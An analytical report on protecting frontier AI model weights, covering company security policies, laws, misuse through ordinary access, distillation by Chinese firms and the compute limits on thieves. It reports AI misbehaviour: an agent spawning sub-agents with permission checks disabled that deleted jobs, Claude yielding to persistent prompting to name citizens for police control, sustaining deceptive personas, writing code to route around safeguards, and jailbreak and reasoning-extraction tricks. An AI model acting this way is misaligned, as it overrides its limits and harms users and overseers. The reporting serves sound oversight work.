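The report came two days after the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. If a model can find ways to break encryption, its weights would be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency. Gupta notes that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

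### The attackers Anthropic does not claim to stop

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections, which it calls ASL-3, are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop these last two groups, according to a review of the report by the cybersecurity blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

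The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than it sounds. In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic used the term for anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. An engineer who works with a model every day and takes a bribe would count as sophisticated, even if she had no training in espionage. RAND designed SL3 partly to stop such insiders, so the exclusion is consistent with the reported rating of just below SL3. Anthropic may still have some defences against them that it does not promise will work.

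The risk report lists ten security measures, including limits on outbound data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, lists of permitted software, physical security keys and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Most of these hinder an outsider with a stolen password, and the two-person rule also hinders an employee acting alone. But Anthropic blacked out caveats about six of the ten in the public version, and Rud.is points out that readers cannot tell which six. Secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it means that outsiders have to take much of what the company says on trust.

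The risk report describes two security failures that a list of measures would not reveal. In one, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody reached the weights. Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, which is encouraging, but it took much longer to notice it.

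In the second incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the agents and found out only because of the damage. An agent or a person quietly copying files would not have left such an obvious sign.

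Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it keeps adding computing power from different suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and because AI is improving faster than the company's defences. It also expects attackers to have more reason to steal model weights as it makes misuse and distillation harder, since theft will be one of the few ways left to use a model without safeguards.

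In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but was not convinced that it could reliably stop a future model from copying itself outside the company. He also noted that the risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review but had not. The company's admissions of weakness are more credible than its reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses.

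### What the companies promise

Many AI companies have published frameworks that explain what they will do as their models become more dangerous. One edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit AI testing organisation METR, counts 11 policies that cover weight security and nine that set capability thresholds. But a promise to protect weights can mean very different things depending on which attacker the company has in mind.

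The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the frameworks that four other companies published in 2025: OpenAI in April, Google DeepMind in September, Meta in February and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in August. Companies change these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 frameworks may not reflect what the other companies promise today.

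| Company | Attackers it undertakes to stop | Capability that triggers protection | Exclusions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Sophisticated insiders; states using new methods |
| OpenAI | Names none, but lists the kinds of security measures it will use | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
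| Google DeepMind | Those covered by SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability | SL2 for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for greatly accelerating AI research, SL4 for automating it | Describes the levels as recommendations, whose value depends on other developers adopting them too |
| Meta | Names none | The ability to enable a catastrophe through cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons | Only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
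| xAI | A motivated attacker who does not work for a state | No particular capability | States |

None of these companies promises to stop a leading state that makes a full effort. Google DeepMind is the most specific. It uses RAND's security levels, but sets only SL2 for a model that helps with cyberattacks. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop a criminal syndicate, which might want such a model. Google may well do more than this minimum, since it has defended itself against state hackers for years.

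Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Rud.is calls this odd because cyber capabilities caused more of the changes in the August risk report than anything else and were why Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models. A company can take precautions that its policy does not require, but outsiders can less easily hold it to them.

A larger gap separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what it commits to doing itself. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. Its own plan for such a model is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a careful company that paused could fall behind and leave careless ones to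 determine how fast development goes.

Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a model that could automate the company's AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, but it would stop waiting if it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A potential victim would want nearly the opposite, because a company is most likely to neglect security in a close race. Anthropic can reply that its delay would do little good if a thief could steal a similar model from someone else.

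### Promises that became weaker

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard promises to protect against. Until then, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders who work for themselves (Anthropic, 2026). It activated ASL-3 for a model the same month.

Anthropic said its main worry at this level was many people making weapons with help from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from someone finding a general way around the safeguards than from someone stealing the weights, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. This resembles the argument that dangerous users can be tolerated if they are few. The weakness is that Anthropic considered the number of potential thieves rather than the number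 of people who might eventually use the stolen model, since one employee could give everyone the weights by publishing them.

Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that under the previous policy, dangerous capabilities triggered specific security requirements, and the company had committed to pausing development if it could not meet them. The new version replaced this with plans for the company, separate recommendations for the industry, and public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". One goal was to begin ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers in the world. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had started those projects, which is progress but does not by itself protect its models.

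There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic kept its narrower promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that it did not, because it runs its models partly in data centres owned by Amazon and Google. Teams of corporate spies at those companies, the essay claims, could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. The argument is reasonable if the promise means that an attempted theft would probably fail, but weaker if it means only that theft is unlikely, since Amazon and Google have a great deal to lose. The essay also infers the data centres' security partly from Anthropic's public recommendations, which are weaker evidence than an inspection.

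xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not release one until August. The delay showed that a company can miss its own safety deadline with little consequence, though it did not necessarily make xAI's model weights less secure.

### Why security falls behind

Some OpenAI employees had been warning about security since before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board (The Indian Express, November 2026). Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. They worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology, partly because anyone with access to its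 code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for new weaknesses. OpenAI said it now reviews its tools regularly, has restricted access to sensitive work, and keeps much of its most sensitive material in separate, tightly controlled places. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

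OpenAI had already tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said DeepSeek had built that model partly by distilling OpenAI's models. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report describes fingerprint checks, computers cut off from the internet, and a rule that nothing could connect to the internet without specific approval. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. These measures are compatible with the later complaints, because a company can guard one important project well while leaving its ordinary code and tools open to too many people.

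Security measures slow a company down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. A rival with looser rules may release its next model first. Delays could also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

A company also bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better security would cost a company $3 billion, mostly in delays, and reduce the chance of a theft from 20 to 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion and do an average of $100 billion of harm to everyone else, the improvement is worth $1 billion to the company and $10 billion to everyone else. The company would lose $2 billion by making the improvement, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost by $8 billion.

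Competition makes this worse because a thief can choose the easiest target. If three companies have equally capable models, a thief might have a 10 percent chance of stealing from either of the first two and a 50 percent chance of stealing from the third. Further spending on security by the first two would protect their own business but hardly change the thief's chances of getting a model like theirs. This is a good argument for a minimum standard that applies to every company with a sufficiently dangerous model, though the third company would still be responsible for its weak security.

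Poor security is also easy to overlook. Managers see the effects of a delayed model immediately, but they may never learn about a successful theft by an intelligence agency. Companies therefore tend to act after an embarrassing incident. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and outside researchers had broken into OpenAI. Reuters' story followed the discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning another "internal security sprint".

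The reassignment shows that a large company can quickly move people to security when its leaders want to, but not how much safer the weights became. Some of the most useful protections, such as new buildings and chips, take years no matter how many software engineers are available.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most direct legal requirement. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the computers that hold it. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

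A company that signs the security chapter must state which attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for states, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The company must also keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, which should help prevent forgotten copies. It has five days to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights. The security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, so they end at about the same time as the early period.

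But the code lets each company choose its security level. A company could choose not to defend against the strongest states if it did not expect them to attack, although this would be hard to justify for a frontier model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these parts of the AI Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines that large are enough to make even a leading developer take the rules seriously, if regulators are willing to find its security inadequate.

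California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The focus on unreleased models is sensible because companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

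SB 53 does not set a minimum level of protection, but a company that breaks its own promises risks a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because modest promises are easier to keep. The penalty is also tiny compared with the cost of serious security or the revenue from releasing a model a few weeks earlier.

Under SB 53, a company must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a frontier model, this duty would therefore not apply until someone was hurt. A law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would count the theft itself as an incident. That would be a considerable improvement, because governments would have a chance to prepare before the thief used the model.

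New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline helps only once someone has noticed an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Recent steps in Washington have not required AI companies to protect their models better. Ro Khanna wrote to five of them to ask about attempted thefts, but his letters could not force them to improve their security. The NSA's December warning was about encryption, not the protection of models. Enforcing Neuberger's demand that companies do more would take a law or regulation that sets a minimum standard, and a way to check that companies meet it.

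### Government help and its limits

Rosen wants the US government to give companies classified assessments of the threats they face and access to security experts. An intelligence agency may know what a company can only guess, such as which companies a foreign state is targeting and which software flaws it uses. An unofficial summary of the February 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy (learn-anthropic.pages.dev) cites RAND's view that robust protection against states would need help from the national security community. Anthropic had argued in an earlier statement that governments and AI companies must both be ready to protect advanced models.

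Governments could also make some attacks less likely by agreeing on safety rules. Anthropic suggests that the security a company needs depends partly on which powerful actors are outside a credible system of such rules, since those inside it would not have to treat one another as threats. An agreement could spare companies a lot of expense and delay. But a state could sign it and keep spying, so a company would be unwise to relax its security until other countries could detect cheating.

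Companies have reasons not to wait for this help. They do not need classified information to limit who can copy weights, log what their agents do, or find all the copies. If they treat state hackers as a problem for the government, they may also neglect measures that would stop criminals. Neuberger's criticism is more persuasive because she knows what the government could offer and still thinks the companies could do much more themselves.

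The government might not be a reliable partner either. Its priorities can change after an election, and US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches. Giving officials detailed knowledge of a company's defences also gives spies more people to try to recruit. Close involvement could give a government more control over the most powerful models, and perhaps a chance to misuse them. An outside inspector who can report problems to more than one authority would reduce that danger but not remove it.

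A company could start most of the work for SL3 immediately, and would need government help mainly for SL4 and SL5. It therefore makes sense for companies to reach SL3 with their own money and staff, and for governments to focus on what companies cannot do alone, such as intelligence sharing, deeper background checks and realistic tests by government hackers.

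## Misuse through ordinary access

Stealing a frontier model takes skill, money and often an accomplice, but anyone with a payment card can open an account to use one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to help run operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Neither used a stolen model or Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

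### The checks on a request

A commercial developer checks for misuse at several points, starting with who may open an account. When a customer sends a request, a filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, looks for signs of a dangerous subject. The main model then answers or refuses, depending on its training, and another filter may read the answer before the customer sees it. Later, software and human investigators look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators also follow up tips from partners and public sources, try to identify who is behind the activity, and ban the accounts.

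| Safeguard | What it catches best | What it misses | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Requests with an obviously harmful purpose | Harmful projects divided into ordinary-looking tasks | Refusals of legitimate work that sounds dangerous |
| Input and output filters | Particular subjects, such as known biological weapons | Subjects the filter does not cover, and ambiguous research | Blocked questions in biology, medicine and security |
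| Account monitoring | Patterns across many conversations | Projects spread over several accounts or companies | Less privacy |
| Identity checks | People with false or missing documents | Resellers, stolen logins, and real people who hide their purpose | Delay, and exclusion of some legitimate users |
| Bans | Further use of a known account | People who return under another name | Loss of service after a mistake |

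Refusal training depends on requests revealing their purpose. Claude turned down explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but it helped with much of their surveillance software, which looks like ordinary programming. Users can also overcome a refusal by persisting. Claude at first refused to write a report for a user connected to a Chinese police academy, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

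Sometimes a single conversation gives the model little reason to refuse. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude resembled those for ordinary role-play and did not reveal the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude still continued the role-play.

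Models may also refuse less reliably when they do more than chat. SOFX reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

A filter can concentrate on one subject, and the company can update it without retraining the main model. But dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks come from honest people. If ten in every million biology questions came from someone planning harm, a filter that caught 95 percent of those and wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of the rest would stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 5,000 honest ones. Blocking that many honest questions may be acceptable when the subject is making a virus more infectious, which few people have a good reason to ask about.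 It is harder to justify across all of biology or computer security, where the filter would block vaccine researchers and the staff who repair software.

### Accounts, identities and bans

Monitoring can find misuse that filters miss, because investigators see many requests together. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that 67.3 percent of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. These figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, so they cannot show what share of misuse its monitoring finds.

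A thief can also pose as a legitimate customer. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole several companies' API keys, which work like passwords for software that uses a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some AI services promise not to keep records of what customers ask, which protects confidential work but makes misuse even harder to detect.

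Anthropic asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country the company does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. Checking every customer is much harder, as Anthropic found in June 2026. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was worried about a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department did not fully lift the order until 30 June.

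Of these measures, only a ban reliably ends an account's access, but it does not undo what the user has already achieved. Anthropic banned the subscriber in Mali, but the surveillance system runs on local computers with other AI models, so the ban did not switch it off. Determined users also come back, and one banned operator was using Claude again within days.

### Research that could support biological weapons

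That operator, which ran a platform for biologists, is in the first of five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its products for biological weapons work.

In the first case, a filter blocked a May request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. They presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's developer made it send biology questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for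 this change because the developer described the problem as excessive refusals.

The second case involved a researcher who spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its better models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the best evidence in the disclosure that filters can reduce harm even when they do not stop a user, although it relies on Anthropic's own estimate.

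The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system could also help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. One of the researchers told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

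The filter was designed to allow the toxin work, since its purpose is to keep known weapons of mass destruction from novices. That priority is sensible for the early period, because novices need the most help from a model and a small group that wants to kill indiscriminately is hard to deter. But the researchers in these cases were trained scientists, several with state support, who needed help with ideas, analysis and paperwork. Filters that stop novices do little to constrain such government programmes.

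Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved. This protects scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account. Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for trying to make a weapon. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

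Asking researchers about their intentions would not settle the matter either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

### Giving defenders the model first

Staged release lets a developer choose a model's first users and add others later, whereas filters try to separate good users from bad ones after both have access. It is one of the few ways to make the early users of a dangerous capability mostly defenders. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the developer can give it first to the companies that make browsers and operating systems, so they can repair the flaws before criminals get a model that could find them.

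Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026, and treated Mythos 5 similarly. When the Commerce Department relaxed its order on 26 June, a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. In September neither model was available to the general public, and Anthropic said its investigators had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models and no attempts to distil them. This is encouraging, because the same investigators found plenty of both on models that anyone could buy.

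Access to Mythos Preview leaked in April, when data-labelling contractors got hold of a key. They were only one step removed from the people Anthropic dealt with, and leaks from a restricted release are most likely to start with people in that position.

Each new partner adds logins that someone could steal or share. If 50 partners each had a 1 percent chance per month of losing control of a login, there would be about a 95 percent chance of at least one such loss within six months. A developer should therefore expect some unauthorised use even of a carefully restricted model, and limit how much any one login can do before someone reviews its activity.

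In September 2026, OpenAI restricted only the cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. Unlike withholding a whole model, this lets ordinary customers use it for everything else. But the restriction then depends on refusals and filters, which those customers can probe for jailbreaks as often as they like, whereas they could not probe a model they had no access to.

Staged release also leaves some defenders out. A large software company is an obvious choice for early access, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to wait, and attackers may reach them before they get access. Who makes the selection also matters. In their letter, the senators complain that Anthropic and the Commerce Department privately negotiated the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

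Anthropic now thinks programmes for trusted users are the only safe option for advanced biology. It wants to check users' institutions as well as their accounts and keep enough data to notice misuse. These checks would exclude most novices and anonymous resellers, but might not exclude the bird flu researcher, who worked at a credible institution.

### How distillation works

A customer can also use ordinary access to build a lasting substitute for the model. In distillation, the original model is the "teacher" and the new one is the "student". An unauthorised campaign usually goes as follows:

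1. The company obtains access, often through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from and spread them over many accounts.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of tasks that require the skills it wants, such as programming.
3. It records the answers and, if possible, the teacher's intermediate reasoning, which shows how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.
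4. It removes poor examples, sometimes by asking the teacher to grade them.
5. It trains the student to produce similar answers.

In the last step, an algorithm goes through each recorded answer one token at a time and checks what probability *p* the student gave to the token the teacher chose. The penalty is −ln *p*, which is 4.6 if the student gave that token a 1 percent chance and 0.7 if it gave it a 50 percent chance. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. Someone with the teacher's weights could compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each step, which would teach the student more from the same number of examples.

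A distilled copy is also inferior to stolen weights in other ways. Its maker needs a reasonably good model to start from. The copy learns best what the campaign's queries covered, and it cannot learn from answers that the original model's safeguards withheld. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that these copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Withholding a model from the public also largely protects it from distillation, but does not prevent theft of its weights.

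Filters may not keep all dangerous abilities out of a copy, though. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the recorded answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for nearly everything. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, so it is hard to say how much effort distillation would save someone who wanted only the dangerous capabilities.

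Developers have tried to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. One company responded by testing over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A safeguard against distillation therefore has to withstand thousands of attempts, because one reliable trick is enough to defeat it.

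### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* draws on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic claimed that operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange 28.8 million messages and answers with Claude. Alibaba had no comment.

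The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which would be normal for a programmer, so checking accounts one by one would probably not have revealed the campaign. At its peak, however, Alibaba's distillation reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each, which is much easier to notice.

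In September Anthropic gave figures for five companies. The Alibaba total covers a longer period than the letter and partly overlaps with it.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
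| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and saving those answers for training. One of these customers was probably linked to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. The customer did not know it was using Claude, and Anthropic's identity checks could cover only the accounts that Moonshot controlled.

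The US government supports the general accusation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. According to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and distillation is at the core of their strategy. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can now download.

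Government backing makes it more likely that large campaigns took place, but the advisory is less convincing on some details. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list a small model that Moonshot could have downloaded, because OpenAI had published its weights.

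The agencies advise American companies to share information and watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, such as accounts that run day and night. The most controversial advice is to alter answers for suspected distillers, or move them to a weaker model, without telling them. This makes it harder for a distiller to work out how it was detected. But an honest business that runs software overnight could also look suspicious, and it would have no way of knowing why its results had got worse.

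Safeguards at one company can also push distillers towards another company's models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable 5's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its employees considered less well protected.

### Copying for profit and copying to cause harm

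These accusations do not show that the Chinese companies want to hurt anyone. The companies mostly copied commercially valuable skills such as programming, reasoning and customer service. They may have broken contracts, and much of the access relied on fake accounts and stolen cards, which is fraud. But copying a rival's product to save money does not by itself make a company a bad actor. Zhipu's campaign is more suspect because the company sought cyber capabilities, although a company could also want those to find and repair flaws.

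American companies have commercial reasons to treat distillation as a security threat. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told Fortune (2026) that the Alibaba case could make investors doubt Anthropic's future profits. In its letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and restrict their access to advanced chips. Both measures would help Anthropic's business even if the copies were harmless. Anthropic itself faces lawsuits from music publishers who say it copied song lyrics without permission to train Claude, which it argues was fair use.

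Distillation is still a security concern. Euronext, the stock exchange operator, carried a report that Anthropic had told the senators distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. If a distilled copy acquires a dangerous capability and the company that made it releases it without adequate safeguards, the early period ends for everyone, whatever the company's motives. The company could count as reckless if it knew about the danger. A company that paid full price and had a licence to distil the same capability could do just as much damage by publishing the result.

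## What limits someone who already has the model

A thief who has copied a frontier model is still constrained if they lack the chips, staff, time or freedom to use it at scale. A thief can be outnumbered without being constrained. For example, an intelligence agency can run far fewer copies than everyone else and still have enough for its purposes.

### How much a shortage of chips prevents

Suppose one running copy of a model needs 16 chips, which is the smallest standard installation for Kimi K2. A criminal group with 1,600 chips could then run 100 copies at once. A developer with 200,000 chips could run 12,500, or 125 times as many.

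That ratio is less reassuring than it looks. Chips process many requests together, so one copy can work on many tasks at once. If each copy handled 50 tasks, the group's 100 copies would be equivalent to 5,000 AI workers. Most of the developer's chips would also be busy with customers. If the developer set aside 1 percent of them for defence, it would have 125 copies against the group's 100. A state with 20,000 chips in its own data centres could run 1,250 copies, which reduces the overall ratio to ten to one.

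Many harmful tasks need little computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

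Many cheap attempts can also make up for a mediocre model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3 has a 10 percent chance each time, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90 percent chance of at least one success. At GLM-5.2's price, those attempts would cost about $1,000. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, each failure would give the owner another chance to notice the attack.

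A shortage of chips therefore limits projects that need thousands of AI workers for months, such as monitoring a whole population or running a large research programme. It does much less to prevent a single break-in, and the limit weakens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. The stolen model would still need its 16 chips, but someone willing to wait could get similar abilities on a much cheaper machine.

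A thief also needs people who can use the model well. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, says in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the software around a model affected his company's test results more than the choice of model did. That software directs the model to the parts of a program worth attacking. Someone who steals only the weights has to find or build it. An intelligence agency could do so quickly, but a terrorist group with no programmers might struggle.

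### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, including China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter controls and describes chip smuggling as rampant. His main argument is that China makes too few advanced chips to train more powerful models than American companies can.

Export controls on chips constrain a thief less than they constrain an honest competitor, because the thief doesn't have to train the model. They may even make theft more attractive, since a country that lacks the chips to train a frontier model may have enough to run one. After a theft, the controls still limit how many copies the country can run and how easily it can improve the model.

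Hendrycks and colleagues proposed several ways to make the controls harder to evade. Sellers would need a licence for each sale of high-end chips, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. The estimate is usually good enough to identify the country, so the chip could shut down if it were somewhere it should not be. It could also need regular permission from its supplier to keep working, or be unable to connect to chips outside an approved group.

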